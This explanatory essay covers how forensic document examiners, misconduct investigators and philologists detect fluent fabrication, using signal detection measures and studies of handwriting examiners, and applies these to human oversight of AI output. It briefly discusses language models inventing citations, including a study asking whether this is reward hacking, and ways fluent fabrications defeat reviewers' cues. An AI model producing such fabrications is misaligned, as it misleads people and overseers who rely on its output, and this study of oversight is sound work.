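# How experts detect fluent fabrication, and what this means for AI oversight

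## What fluent fabrication is and how detection is measured

Fluent fabrication is invented material that seems genuine, such as a forged signature, a pseudo-ancient letter, trial data for patients nobody examined, or a reference to a paper nobody wrote. It is fluent if it lacks the surface faults, such as clumsy wording or a wrong format, that would make a competent reader suspicious. Forensic document examiners detect it by comparing handwriting, philologists (scholars of historical texts) by dating documents from their language, and journal referees and misconduct investigators by looking for results that no experiment produced. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now produce the same kind of material as a by-product, and the people who check their output have a similar task. Whether the older skills help them is partly an empirical question, and answering it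 requires a common vocabulary because the fields that study detection label detection errors in conflicting ways.

### Fabrication and its neighbours

The US Office of Research Integrity, the federal body that handles misconduct in publicly funded health research, defines fabrication as making up data or results and recording or reporting them. Here the term covers any invented material presented as a record of something real, such as an author, a source or a measurement. A nurse in a drug trial who writes down blood pressures for patients she never saw has fabricated them. If she measured 120 but typed 210, she made an honest error, because the wrong number came from a real measurement. A student who hands in a page copied from a book commits plagiarism rather than fabrication, because the page has a real source and only the credit is false. A nephew who signs his dead aunt's name to a will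 commits forgery, which is fabrication intended to deceive.

US federal regulations (eCFR) allow a finding of research misconduct only if the person acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. The Office of Research Integrity's *Guidance on Honest Error* (2025) describes how universities can distinguish fabrication from an honest mistake. Investigators check the raw data and laboratory notebooks, look for a pattern in other papers and grant applications, and ask whether most of the errors pushed the data towards the hypothesis.

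A language model can fabricate without any such state of mind. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation and got three plausible but wrong titles, each with a different year. Their explanation is statistical and doesn't involve any wish to deceive. In its first stage of training, a model learns to produce text that resembles existing text. It can learn spelling this way because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays follow none, so a model that has seen a birthday once or never has nothing to generalise from when a sentence calls for the date. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model fresh from this stage should invent at least 20% of birthdays. Later training could correct the habit, but most tests of models award a point for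 a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so guessing can't lower a model's score. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, likewise does not claim that the models whose invented citations he counted were strategically deceptive.

Without a motive to look for, a checker loses a useful clue. An investigator can ask who gains from the aunt's will, and checking whether errors favour the hypothesis makes sense when a researcher has a stake in it. But nobody benefits when a model invents a birthday. If Kalai and colleagues are right, a checker can better locate a model's fabrications by looking at how obscure the facts are than by asking who has an interest in them.

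### What AI oversight asks of a person

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. People monitor the system's operation and output and intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law calls for it. In one of the paper's examples, a radiologist reviews an AI tool's reading of a head scan and overrides it where it is wrong. Fabrication matters most when people check output, alone or with tools, to approve an answer, correct it or train the system. According to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), the job typically goes to domain experts, who can judge whether an output is accurate, or to people trained to spot AI failures.

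According to Gaube and colleagues, monitoring requires that the relevant cues be available to the overseer, and that the overseer notice them and interpret them correctly. Fluent fabrication makes those cues unavailable. An invented reference has an author, a year and a journal, just as a real one does, so reading the page more closely won't expose it and the overseer has to look elsewhere.

### Three kinds of evidence

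A checker can draw on features of the item itself, on comparison with known samples, and on records outside the item.

Features of the item are usually the easiest evidence to check, because the checker needs only the item itself. They include anachronisms (words or facts that did not exist at the document's supposed date), columns of figures that do not add up, and phrasing typical of machines. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, found that practised readers recognised AI-written articles partly by stock words such as "vibrant" and "crucial". This evidence is limited because fluent fabrications are, by definition, polished in style. Some internal faults, such as impossible arithmetic, can survive a good deal of polish, but a sufficiently careful fabrication need not contain them.

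Known samples are writing or other material of established origin. Handwriting examiners compare a questioned text with several texts by a known writer, a procedure that *Accuracy and reliability of forensic handwriting comparisons* (Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues, 2022) tested on a large scale. Such a comparison can expose a fake that has no internal fault, but it requires a real original, so it can't be used to check a reference to a paper that does not exist.

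Some questions can be settled only with records outside the item, such as laboratory notebooks, library catalogues, patient files and the documented history of an object's owners. Naboulsi argues that checking whether a reference points to any work at all requires a search of the published literature. The polish of the reference does not affect the result. Searching takes time, and records have gaps, so failure to find something is weaker evidence than finding it. Naboulsi's automated checker searched the web, and when its searches got worse, it failed to confirm real works and so reported too many fabrications.

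### Scoring a detector

Each verdict has four possible outcomes. A hit is a fabrication or wrong answer that the checker flags, and a miss is one that the checker accepts. A false alarm is a genuine or correct item that the checker flags, and the fourth outcome is one that the checker accepts. The hit rate is the share of fabricated or wrong items that the checker flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of genuine or correct items that the checker flags. Both rates are needed because a checker who flags everything has a perfect hit rate, and one who flags nothing never raises a false alarm.

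Signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study perception, combines the two. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the standard account. Suppose each document arouses some degree of suspicion in the checker. Fakes arouse more on average, but both groups vary, so that on a graph they form two overlapping bell curves. The checker flags every document whose suspicion exceeds a certain level, the decision threshold (the theory's "criterion"). Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations:

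$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false alarm rate})$$

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is about 1.28 and z(0.05) is about −1.64. A d′ of zero means the checker cannot tell fakes from genuine items. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply the same theory to people who oversee AI.

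Suppose an expert reviews 1,000 documents, of which 20 are fakes, and catches 90% of the fakes but wrongly flags 5% of the 980 genuine documents. That makes 18 hits, 2 misses and 49 false alarms. Only 18 of the 67 flagged documents, or 27%, are fakes, even though the expert is good at telling fakes from genuine documents, with a d′ of 1.28 + 1.64, or about 2.9.

The low figure comes from the base rate, the share of fakes among everything the expert examines. In terms of odds, the arithmetic is a single multiplication:

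$$\frac{20}{980} \times \frac{0.90}{0.05} = \frac{18}{49}$$

The first fraction is the odds that a document is a fake before anyone looks at it. The second, the likelihood ratio, measures how much a flag from this expert is worth, and here it is 18. If 200 of the 1,000 documents were fakes, the same expert's flags would be right 82% of the time. With a single fake in the pile, they would be right about 2% of the time. (This assumes that the expert works the same way at every base rate, which real examiners may not.)

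Accuracy is a poor measure of detection when fabrications are this rare. The expert judges 949 of the 1,000 documents correctly, but a colleague who approves every document without reading it gets 980 right, because only 20 are fabricated.

### Moving the threshold

The expert can become stricter or more lenient without getting better at telling fakes from genuine documents. In the table, d′ stays at 2.9 and the pile always has 20 fakes among 1,000 documents, so only the level of suspicion at which the expert flags a document changes. Counts are rounded averages.

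| Suspicion needed for a flag | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Fakes caught | Genuine documents flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 27% | 20 | 269 | 7% |
| As in the example | 90% | 5% | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| High | 73% | 1% | 15 | 10 | 60% |
| Very high | 43% | 0.1% | 9 | 1 | 90% |

The best row depends on how much harm each kind of error does. A hospital that checks drug doses would probably accept hundreds of needless second looks to avoid one miss, while a university that accuses students of cheating should want something near the bottom row. Moving the threshold cannot reduce both kinds of error at once. Reducing both requires a higher d′, which means better evidence or a more skilled reader.

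Confusing sensitivity with threshold leads to the wrong remedy. Stanislaw and Todorov give the example of factory inspectors, who often catch fewer faulty items as a shift wears on. The usual cause is a change in threshold, so measures to restore sensitivity would not help. They also describe how radiologists classified the same X-ray differently, partly because their thresholds differed. Radiologists were then told to go through all images with a lenient threshold and re-examine the suspicious ones with a strict one.

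Small shifts in the decision threshold can greatly change the strength of the evidence a match provides. Thompson (2023), in *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility*, fitted a signal detection model to test results from fingerprint examiners, who look for a match between two prints. At the threshold the examiners used, they were about 500 times as likely to declare a match when the prints came from the same finger as when they did not. Lowering the threshold by roughly a quarter of a standard deviation halved that ratio to about 250, and lowering it by one standard deviation reduced it to 39. An examiner who has heard that the suspect confessed might make such a shift without noticing. Thompson's model has two thresholds, and examiners whose impression falls between them report the comparison as inconclusive. In his fit, the two bell curves also differ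 in width. The simple formula for d′ assumes equal widths. When the widths differ, d′ changes with the threshold, so values from different studies are only roughly comparable.

Software that looks for machine-written text also has thresholds. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports tests of two commercial detectors on essays from before the release of ChatGPT, so any flag was a false alarm. Both detectors rarely labeled these essays "AI", but the false alarm rate of one, GPTZero, rose about tenfold when "mixed" labels and low-confidence verdicts also counted as flags. Rates vary even more between products. *Style as a Confound* (2026) gives false alarm rates from under 1% to nearly 100% on one set of human-written academic texts. Ranking detectors requires their hit rates as well, because a program that never flags anything would have no false alarms.

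### Two meanings of "false positive"

Many studies use the terms "false positive" and "false negative" instead of "miss" and "false alarm". A positive is whatever the researchers set out to find, which differs between fields. Russell and colleagues looked for AI-written text, so their false positive is a human-written article that a reader took for AI-written, which is a false alarm. Hicklin and colleagues looked for a shared writer, so their false positive is a text that an examiner wrongly attributed to the known writer. If that text is the nephew's will, the examiner has accepted a forgery, which is a miss. A 3% false positive rate in one literature and a 3% rate in the other therefore measure opposite mistakes.

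### The fakes nobody counts

Hit and miss rates are both fractions of the total number of fakes, which nobody knows outside an experiment. An archive that has exposed 18 forgeries may have held 20 or 200, because the undetected ones are still catalogued as genuine. Known fakes are also a biased sample. Clumsy forgeries are more likely to be exposed, so an expert who studies exposed forgeries learns mostly from failures. False alarms can also stay hidden, since few people re-examine an item after an expert has rejected it.

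Experience alone does not give examiners reliable estimates of error rates. *Surveying practicing firearm examiners* describes an earlier survey in which Murrie and colleagues asked 183 forensic examiners about error rates. For disciplines that compare patterns, such as fingerprints, estimates of the false positive rate ranged from "impossible" to 50%, and 79% of the examiners could not name a source for their estimate.

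To measure misses, researchers therefore need items whose true status they know and the examiners do not. Forensic scientists call a test with such items a black-box study, because it records the examiners' answers but not how they reached them. Using old material, such as the essays from before ChatGPT, is easier, but it can measure only false alarms because none of the items are fake.

Results from even a good experiment transfer imperfectly to the field, partly because the experiment's base rate is usually artificial. Half the articles in each of Russell and colleagues' tests were machine-written. At that base rate, 95% of the flags raised by the expert in the worked example would be correct, instead of 27%. Thompson adds that examiners who know they are taking a test may set different thresholds from those they use in casework.

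Unanswered questions distort the results further. *Hierarchical Bayesian non-response models for error rates in forensic black-box studies* (Khan and Carriquiry, 2023) reanalysed a study of palm prints in which only 226 of the 328 enrolled examiners answered anything. Many of those skipped items or chose "inconclusive". The original study reported that examiners wrongly declared a match in 0.4% of comparisons between different people's prints, counting inconclusive answers as correct. When Khan and Carriquiry modelled the missing answers, the rate rose to at least 8.4%, and to over 28% when they treated inconclusive answers as missing too. These estimates depend heavily on the model, because the original study released no information about the items that examiners left blank. Still, they show that a very low published error rate can mean little when examiners may decline the hard cases.

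As one remedy, Thompson cites a recommendation by the American Association for the Advancement of Science that laboratories mix samples of known origin into routine casework, so that examiners do not know when they are being tested. The same method could work for AI output, with errors planted among the answers that a reviewer checks each day, provided that they are as fluent as the system's own errors.

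## Comparing questioned handwriting with known samples

A forensic document examiner checks whether a nephew signed his aunt's name to her will by comparing the signature with ones she is known to have written. Researchers have tested how well this works, both with handwriting that happens to look alike and with deliberate forgeries.

### From the questioned page to an opinion

Most examiners use a method called ACE-V, short for analysis, comparison, evaluation and verification. In 2021 a working group of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a detailed map of its steps.

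Analysis begins with the questioned writing alone. Ideally the examiner has not yet seen any known samples or heard about the case, because expectations can bias judgement. The examiner checks whether the document is an original or a copy and whether it contains enough complex writing to analyse, which a few tick marks would not provide. The examiner then notes how the writer constructs each letter, the order and direction of strokes, and the proportions, slant, spacing and pen pressure, as well as how much each feature varies. NIST illustrates variation with six ways to construct a capital E. A writer who uses one or two of them shows narrow variation, and one who uses three or four shows wide variation. An examiner would not expect one person to use five or six unless that person was deliberately changing their writing.

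The examiner analyses the known samples in the same way. A suspect who writes samples on request can repeat the exact words of the questioned text, but may be nervous or may disguise their handwriting. Everyday writing from forms, letters and cheques better shows the person's natural range. It should date from about the same time as the questioned text, since signatures from twenty years earlier may be a poor guide to how an ill, elderly woman signed her will. Textbooks recommend anywhere from 6 to 20 known signatures. The examiner also looks for signs that someone else wrote some of the "known" samples, because that would make the rest of the comparison unreliable.

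In the comparison stage, the examiner compares the same kinds of writing (cursive with cursive, signatures with signatures) and classifies each feature as similar, dissimilar or absent from one of the samples. In the evaluation stage, the examiner judges how strong the evidence is. According to NIST, this requires considering how often such similar features occur in one person's writing and how often they occur in different people's writing, through chance or imitation. Dividing the first frequency by the second would give a likelihood ratio, but few examiners calculate one, and nobody has rigorously measured how these features vary within and between writers. Of the 86 examiners whom Hicklin and colleagues tested, 76 used no probabilities in their reports.

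Examiners express their opinion in words. A common scale has five levels: the known writer wrote the text, probably wrote it, no conclusion, probably did not write it, and did not write it. To identify the writer firmly, the examiner needs a combination of distinctive shared features, no important limitation in the material, and no significant dissimilarity left unexplained. Illness, alcohol or an awkward writing surface can explain a dissimilarity. No explicit criteria define how much similarity is enough, so examiners set this threshold themselves. A second examiner then verifies the conclusion.

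### Why imitation slows the pen

Examiners call an attempt to imitate someone else's writing a simulation. Even when the letters have the right shape, the way the pen moved can reveal the imitation. NIST's list of signs includes slow speed, a shaky or uneven line, hesitations, and strokes that start and end bluntly. Forgers may also lift the pen in unexpected places or retouch a letter.

These traces appear because a signature is a practised movement. The aunt signed her name by habit, without steering the pen around each curve. The nephew can see the shape but hasn't learned the movement, so he has to guide the pen by eye and correct it as he goes. This difference can be measured. People normally make long strokes faster than short ones, so a long stroke takes only slightly more time. Movement scientists call this isochrony. *Nonadherence to the isochrony principle in forged signatures*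 reports that when people forged signatures, stroke time rose much more steeply with stroke length. In an example from Caligiuri (2013), the slope of the line relating duration to size was 0.019 for a genuine signature and 0.417 for a forged one. The nephew could smooth the line by writing faster, but he would then have less time to correct the shape, and his own habits would be more likely to show.

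Examiners usually see only the ink and must infer the movement from it, which makes the cues ambiguous. Illness can cause tremor as well as forgery can, so the aunt's last genuine signature might look forged to someone who has seen only her earlier ones. Pen lifts are less reliable evidence of forgery than their reputation suggests. Dewhurst, Ballantyne and Found (2015), in *Exploring the significance of pen lifts as predictors of signature simulation behaviour*, counted them in 2,280 simulated signatures and 285 genuine ones. In 67% of the simulations, the forger had copied both the number and the placement of the lifts. Extra lifts appeared in 22%, so an examiner who relied only on them would catch about one forgery in five. Another 12% had too few lifts, and neither difference was statistically significant.

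A match that is too close is also suspicious. Nobody writes a long passage exactly the same way twice, so if words or letters in two documents coincide when the examiner lays one over the other, someone may have cut and pasted them.

Apart from such copying, the cues arise because imitating a signature is physically harder than signing one's own name. A language model has no such physical difficulty when it invents a reference, so the reference may contain no equivalent of a shaky line.

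### When two people happen to write alike

The largest test of handwriting examiners used natural handwriting, with no deliberate imitation, requested distortion or signatures. Hicklin and colleagues assembled 180 sets, each with one questioned text, usually about half a page long, and up to five samples from a known writer. The difficulty came from chance resemblance between writers. The researchers looked for similar handwriting among more than 4,500 writers, with help from laypeople and a computer program, and left out pairs that their own experts considered easy. Each of the 86 examiners was assigned 100 sets to judge over about ten months.

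Here a wrong attribution is a miss and a wrong rejection is a false alarm. The table shows how the examiners' opinions were distributed.

| Examiner's opinion | Same writer | Different writers |
|---|---|---|
| Known writer wrote it | 54.0% | 3.1% |
| Probably wrote it | 34.3% | 4.8% |
| No conclusion | 8.5% | 14.7% |
| Probably did not write it | 2.1% | 47.8% |
| Did not write it | 1.1% | 29.6% |

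When the samples came from different writers, 3.1% of opinions were definite misses, meaning that the examiner attributed both samples to the same person. Including "probable" opinions raised the miss rate to 7.9%. When one person had written both samples, the false alarm rate was 1.1% for definite opinions and 3.2% with "probable" ones included. Examiners were much more willing to identify a writer firmly than to rule one out, partly because a few pages cannot show all the ways a person might write.

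The rate of definite misses was 8.7% on the ten sets in which the two writers were twins and 2.5% on the other different-writer sets. One pair of twins misled most of the 48 examiners who saw it. Thirteen definitely attributed the text to the wrong twin, and another 19 thought that twin had probably written it. Some examiners saw this pair twice, which brought the definite misses to 23. In 19 of those 23 cases, the examiner rated the comparison "easy" or "very easy", and none rated it "difficult". Across the whole study, examiners also rated most of the comparisons that led to definite misses as easy. A laboratory that asked for a second opinion only on difficult cases would therefore leave most of these errors uncorrected.

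A second opinion on every case should do better. When one examiner made a definite miss, another examiner who judged the same set repeated it only 7.9% of the time and chose "probably wrote it" in another 11.7% of cases. These are averages, though, and on the worst pair of twins, a second examiner would have been more likely to support the wrong attribution than to oppose it. Verification works well against one examiner's lapses, but poorly when the documents themselves are misleading.

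Eight examiners made 61 of the 114 definite misses. Formal training was associated with more caution. The 63 examiners who had at least two years of supervised training, and had not testified in court before finishing it, gave a definite opinion 35% of the time. The other 23 did so 60% of the time, and they included the five examiners with the highest rates of definite misses. When the better-trained group firmly identified a writer, they were right 95.2% of the time, compared with 89.6% for the others. But the less trained examiners also gave more correct definite answers. A stricter threshold for giving definite opinions would produce this pattern by itself, so the figures do not show that training made anyone better at telling two people's handwriting apart.

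### What to do with "no conclusion"

The psychologist Jeff Kukucka objected to the headline figure of 3.1% and recalculated it in *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates* (2022).

| Change to the calculation | Errors / opinions | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original: definite misses among all opinions | 114 / 3,713 | 3.1% |
| Leave out "no conclusion" | 114 / 3,166 | 3.6% |
| Add "probably wrote it" to the errors | (114 + 147) / 3,166 | 8.2% |
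| Keep only examiners who judged every assigned set | 217 / 2,388 | 9.1% |

He argues that keeping 547 undecided answers in the denominator in effect counts them as correct. He adds the "probable" errors because, in his reading of the research, jurors give them as much weight as definite ones. Finally, he removes examiners who, he says, declined some of the comparisons, which real casework does not allow.

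The count of 147 is wrong. Hicklin and colleagues' original paper puts "probable" misses at 4.8% of 3,713 opinions, or about 178. *Reply to Kukucka* (Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues, 2022) gives 9.3% as the correct result of Kukucka's method, which implies 179 or 180 such misses. The error made his case look weaker. With the right count, his second change alone raises the rate above his final figure of 9.1%.

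The reply also rejects his reasons. An undecided answer counts as neither an error nor a correct answer, so an examiner who gives many of them has a low rate of correct opinions. Examiners say "probably" to convey weaker evidence, and the reply denies that the juror studies Kukucka cites show that this distinction is lost. It also denies that examiners could skip hard sets. Participants could stop early but could not choose their comparisons, and the researchers had arranged the order so that even half of the sets would be representative. This is a good answer to the charge of skipping hard sets, although examiners who finished may still differ from those who gave up.

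Both sides have a point, because the two rates measure different things. The 3.1% is the chance that a comparison between different writers ends in a definite wrong attribution. The 9.3% is the chance that an examiner who leans one way on such a comparison leans the wrong way. Someone who has to act on the document also needs to know what happens to the undecided cases. Suppose a bank pays out on every signed form unless the examiner reports that the customer did not, or probably did not, write it. With the rates in this study, it would accept 22.6% of the texts by other people (3.1 + 4.8 + 14.7) and reject 3.2% of the genuine ones. If the bank instead refused every undecided form, it would accept 7.9% of the texts by other people but reject 11.7% of the genuine ones. A person who reviews an AI system's answers faces the same choice, since they must either release or withhold each doubtful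 answer.

### Catching deliberate forgeries

Moshe Kam and colleagues ran the first controlled comparison of examiners and laypeople on signatures (*Signature authentication by forensic document examiners*, 2001). Participants compared six known signatures with six questioned ones, without knowing how many of the questioned signatures were genuine. The paper's "Type I error" is a miss and its "Type II error" is a false alarm.

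| | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Examiners | 0.49% | 7.05% |
| Laypeople | 6.47% | 26.1% |

Paying the laypeople under three incentive schemes made no significant difference, so lack of effort probably does not explain the gap. The examiners' false alarm rate was higher than their miss rate, unlike in the study of natural handwriting. This may be because people who know they are looking for forgeries treat any oddity as a sign of forgery.

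Examiners did better than laypeople on both kinds of error, which a single stricter or more lenient threshold could not achieve. But examiners can also give inconclusive opinions. If they move their thresholds for "genuine" and "forged" further apart, they will give more of these opinions and make fewer errors of both kinds, without getting any better at telling forgeries from genuine signatures.

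*The Initial Profiling Trial of a Program* (Found and Rogers, 2003) reports an error rate of only 0.04% in an Australian trial of handwriting examiners. Two academics each studied nine signatures by a colleague. Every day for a week, each practised the signature 15 times and then forged it 12 times, producing 168 forgeries in total. Twenty examiners, most of whom worked in pairs or threes, compared these forgeries and 92 signatures by the colleague with 21 known samples. They gave 5,200 opinions on who had signed, and two were wrong.

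Yet 3,358 of the 3,360 opinions on the forgeries were inconclusive and the other two were the errors, so no examiner correctly stated that someone other than the colleague had written a forged signature. Leaving out the inconclusive answers, as Kukucka recommends, raises the error rate on forgeries from under 0.1% to 100%. Both errors came from a single answer booklet on which two or more examiners had agreed, so review by another examiner had not prevented them.

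Neither percentage fairly measures the examiners' skill, because they also judged separately whether the writer had signed naturally. They recognised 95.6% of the forgeries as simulated or disguised, gave no opinion on 4.3%, and called 0.1% natural. They never called a genuine signature simulated.

The examiners had good reason to stop there. The colleague had also written 21 signatures meant to look like someone else's forgeries, as a person might do who planned to disown a contract later. Examiners recognised 92.9% of these as unnatural but almost never gave an opinion on who had written them. Writers suppress their own habits when they slowly copy a shape, so an examiner can detect an imitation without being able to tell who wrote it.

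Bird, Found and colleagues (2010) found the same pattern in a larger set of trials, reported in *Forensic handwriting examiners' opinions on the process of production*. In 87.9% of 4,368 inconclusive opinions about who had written simulated signatures, the examiner had correctly noticed that the signature was not natural. Of 241 misleading opinions on signatures that people had disguised themselves, 167 came from examiners who had detected the unnatural writing but wrongly attributed it to another writer. Bird and colleagues therefore suggest that examiners could report whether a signature looks natural without saying who wrote it. That is often all a client needs, since a bank, for example, can refuse a doubtful signature without knowing who forged it.

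Experts make fewer errors than laypeople partly because they decline to answer more often, but this doesn't explain the whole gap. *A comparative review of error rates in forensic handwriting examination* (Crot and Marquis, 2024) averaged the results of many studies. Experts were wrong 2.63% of the time and inconclusive 21.96% of the time, while laypeople were wrong 20.16% of the time and inconclusive 8.13% of the time. Assuming these are all percentages of total answers, we can roughly estimate what would happen if everyone had tossed a coin instead of declining to answer. Half of those guesses would be wrong, raising the error rate to about 14% for experts and 24% for laypeople.

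Laypeople seem especially prone to see a match where there is none. *Writer identification by professional document examiners* (1997) reports a test with no imitated handwriting, in which laypeople wrongly matched 38.3% of documents and professionals wrongly matched 6.5%.

### Better forgers and simpler signatures

The forgers in Found and Rogers's trial had practised for a week. A 2008 trial tested whether more skilled forgers, including calligraphers, could deceive examiners. Forty-two examiners judged 100 signatures, some genuine, some disguised and some simulated. Of the 3,100 opinions, more than half (1,622) were inconclusive, 1,254 were correct and 224 were misleading. When examiners reached a conclusion, they were wrong 15% of the time.

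Examiners gave misleading opinions (misses) about four times as often on forgeries by calligraphers as on forgeries by laypeople. The same examiners judged both sets of forgeries, so the difference is most likely due to the forgers' skill. Calligraphers are trained to reproduce unfamiliar shapes with a smooth line, so they presumably lose less fluency when they imitate a signature. This lowers d′, and examiners can then keep their miss rate down only by rejecting more genuine signatures or giving more inconclusive opinions.

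*Forensic Document Examiners' Expertise in the Examination of Text-Based Signatures* (Hammond, 2009) describes a small trial in which forgers also differed in skill. Eight amateurs produced 45 simulations, and only one of the amateurs deceived anybody. Eleven examiners submitted eight sets of answers containing 480 opinions, of which 47.9% were inconclusive and 8 were misleading. All 8 misleading opinions came from one set, and 7 of them concerned the successful forger's work. Averaging over forgers and examiners can hide this combination of a talented forger and a vulnerable examiner.

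Miss rates for imitated writing therefore vary a great deal between tests. ASFDE, the professional society for Australia and New Zealand, summarises several of these tests in its *Statement on Error Rates Associated with Handwriting and Signature Examinations* (2023). In five trials with handwritten text, examiners misjudged 0.96% of samples that another person had written naturally and 16.7% of those in which another person had imitated the known writer. The error rate for imitations was only 0.8% in the first three trials, so it must have been much higher in the last two. ASFDE suggests that the later samples were harder or the examiners were tired.

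Kam's group also tested longer documents. *Simulation Detection in Handwritten Documents by Forensic Document Examiners* (2015) reports that 19 examiners never mistook genuine writing for a simulation. ASFDE gives their miss rate as 9.97%, about twenty times the 0.49% in the 2001 signature test. With so few examiners and such different material, the increase doesn't establish a trend, but it does show that 0.49% shouldn't be quoted as the miss rate for forgeries in general.

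A quick squiggle is also easier to forge than a long signature with many loops and changes of direction, which gives the forger more chances to make mistakes. *Assessing the complexity of handwritten signatures* explains that examiners therefore tend to reach stronger and more reliable conclusions about complex signatures.

In *How signature complexity affects expert and lay ability*, Scurich, Angel and colleagues (2024) tested 45 examiners from nine countries and 101 novices on nine signature comparisons. For signatures of low, medium and high complexity, the examiners' true-positive rates were 65%, 79% and 79%, and their true-negative rates were 73%, 95% and 83%, giving a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.0, 2.5 and 1.8. With so few comparisons, the difference between medium and high complexity may be due to the particular signatures used. Examiners outperformed novices on medium- and high-complexity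 signatures but not on the simplest ones, which contained too little writing for expertise to make a difference.

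## Dating a text by its language and content

Most ancient texts survive only in later copies, so handwriting is little help in dating them, and philologists judge them by their wording and content. The date and author's name on a document limit what it can contain, including its words and grammar, the towns and offices it mentions, and the books it quotes. A critic works out these limits and looks for violations, and a single one can be enough to show that the date or author is false. If a letter mentions a town founded three centuries after its supposed author died, he did not write it, however convincing the rest may be.

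Dating a text by its language and content works much better for exposing a forgery than for showing that a text is genuine. Even a hundred correct details barely raise the odds that a letter is genuine, because a well-read forger would get them right too.

### What can give a forged text away

An anachronism, such as the town in the letter, is nearly decisive if the critic can rule out innocent explanations. A copyist may have replaced an old place name with the current one, or added a sentence of his own. The critic may also be wrong about when a word came into use, since the oldest surviving example is rarely its first use.

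Finding internal contradictions requires less outside knowledge, because the critic only has to compare one passage with another. But contradictions are weaker evidence, because honest writers contradict themselves too.

A text may borrow from a source written after its supposed date. Similar wording suggests two texts are related, but it does not show which one borrowed from the other, or whether both drew on a third. Shared mistakes are more useful than shared correct wording, because two people can independently write the same correct phrase but will rarely make the same arbitrary slip in the same place.

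Contemporaries may also fail to mention something they should have known about. How much this silence counts depends on how likely they were to mention it and how likely the mention was to survive. Silence about an emperor giving away half his empire counts for more than silence about a private letter, which nobody would expect a chronicler to record.

### Valla and the Donation of Constantine

The Donation of Constantine is a decree in which Constantine, the first Christian emperor of Rome (306–337), grants Pope Sylvester I and his successors authority over the western half of the empire. Popes cited it for centuries in their quarrels with kings and emperors. Lorenzo Valla, an Italian scholar of Latin, attacked it as a forgery in 1440. He had a motive, since his employer, King Alfonso, was fighting the pope for control of Naples. Pugliese (1992), in *The Power of the Text in Humanist Culture*,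 describes the attack as a courtroom speech, full of insults, in which Valla cross-examines the forger phrase by phrase.

In one phrase, Constantine issues his decree together with "all our satraps" and the Senate. Satraps were provincial governors in ancient Persia. Valla objected that he had never read of a satrap in Roman councils or in any Roman province. Later scholars support him and add that people in Rome applied the word to high officials in the mid-eighth century, about 400 years after Constantine.

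Another passage places the pope above four other great bishoprics, including Constantinople. But Constantine supposedly issued the decree within days of his conversion, before he had founded Constantinople, when the town there was still called Byzantium. Later, the decree announces his plan to build a city on that site and name it after himself. The first passage is therefore an anachronism, and it contradicts the later one in a way that a reader could notice without knowing any Roman history.

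Valla also looked outside the text. The medieval law book that contained the Donation gave a biography of Saint Sylvester as its source. Copies of the biography were common, but Valla knew of none that included the grant. He owned coins that Constantine had struck after becoming a Christian. If the popes had ruled Rome at that time, he argued, they would have struck coins too, but nobody had ever seen a papal coin from that time. Historians of the period did not mention the grant either.

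According to *Reginald Pecock and Lorenzo Valla on the Donation of Constantine*, Pecock, an English bishop, reached the same verdict as Valla at about the same time, without having read him, mainly by comparing chronicles. Agreement between two critics who used different methods is better evidence than either verdict alone.

Some of Valla's arguments were wrong, but his case did not depend on any one of them. He relied on a letter by an earlier pope, Melchiades, which is as obvious a forgery as the Donation itself. He ridiculed the forger for providing the clergy with bedfellows, but his copy of the text was faulty, and better manuscripts have a word for guards. He also mocked the use of *seu*, which means "or" in classical Latin, where the sense required "and". In the eighth century *seu* often meant "and", so Valla had found a clue to when the forger lived and mistook it for bad grammar.

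Valla never tried to say when the forger wrote, and scholars still disagree. In 1889 the historian Paul Scheffer-Boichorst matched phrases in the Donation with letters of Pope Paul I and placed the forgery in the papal offices between 752 and 767. This became the usual view. Fried (2007), in *Donation of Constantine and Constitutum Constantini*, objects that the matching phrases show only that the forger had read such letters. He finds borrowings from a church council of 798 and from a document that Charlemagne issued in 806, and suggests that monks in what is now northern France composed the text around 833. But another historian had argued that the council borrowed from the Donation, which would make the forgery older than 798. Identifying the forger is harder than showing that the decree is not Constantine's, because it requires ruling out everybody else rather than finding one thing Constantine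 could not have written.

The exposure did not end belief in the gift either. Around 1600 the church historian Cardinal Baronius accepted that the document was false but insisted, according to Fried, that Constantine had made the donation. Valla's remarks about satraps and Constantinople don't refute this, because they concern only the document. The missing coins and the historians' silence are evidence against the donation itself.

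### Bentley and the Letters of Phalaris

Phalaris ruled the Greek city of Acragas in Sicily in the sixth century BC and was notorious for his cruelty. A collection of 148 letters survives under his name. In the 1690s English writers were arguing over whether ancient or modern authors were better, and Sir William Temple cited the letters in favour of the ancients. He believed the letters and Aesop's fables were the oldest prose works outside scripture, and among the best.

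Richard Bentley, the royal librarian, replied in 1697 with *A Dissertation upon the Epistles of Phalaris, Themistocles, Socrates, Euripides, and Others*, which begins by quoting Temple's praise and then sets out to show that the letters are centuries younger than Phalaris. He published a much longer version in 1699. In one letter Phalaris borrows money from the people of Phintia, a town that Phintias did not found until about 280 BC. In another he gives his doctor cups of a kind named after Thericles, a potter who worked more than a century after Phalaris died. The letters also quote books written after his time and treat Zancle and Messana as two towns, although these are the older and newer names of one place.

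Phalaris's subjects spoke Doric Greek, but the letters are in an artificial form of Attic, the dialect of Athens, that writers adopted some five centuries after his death.

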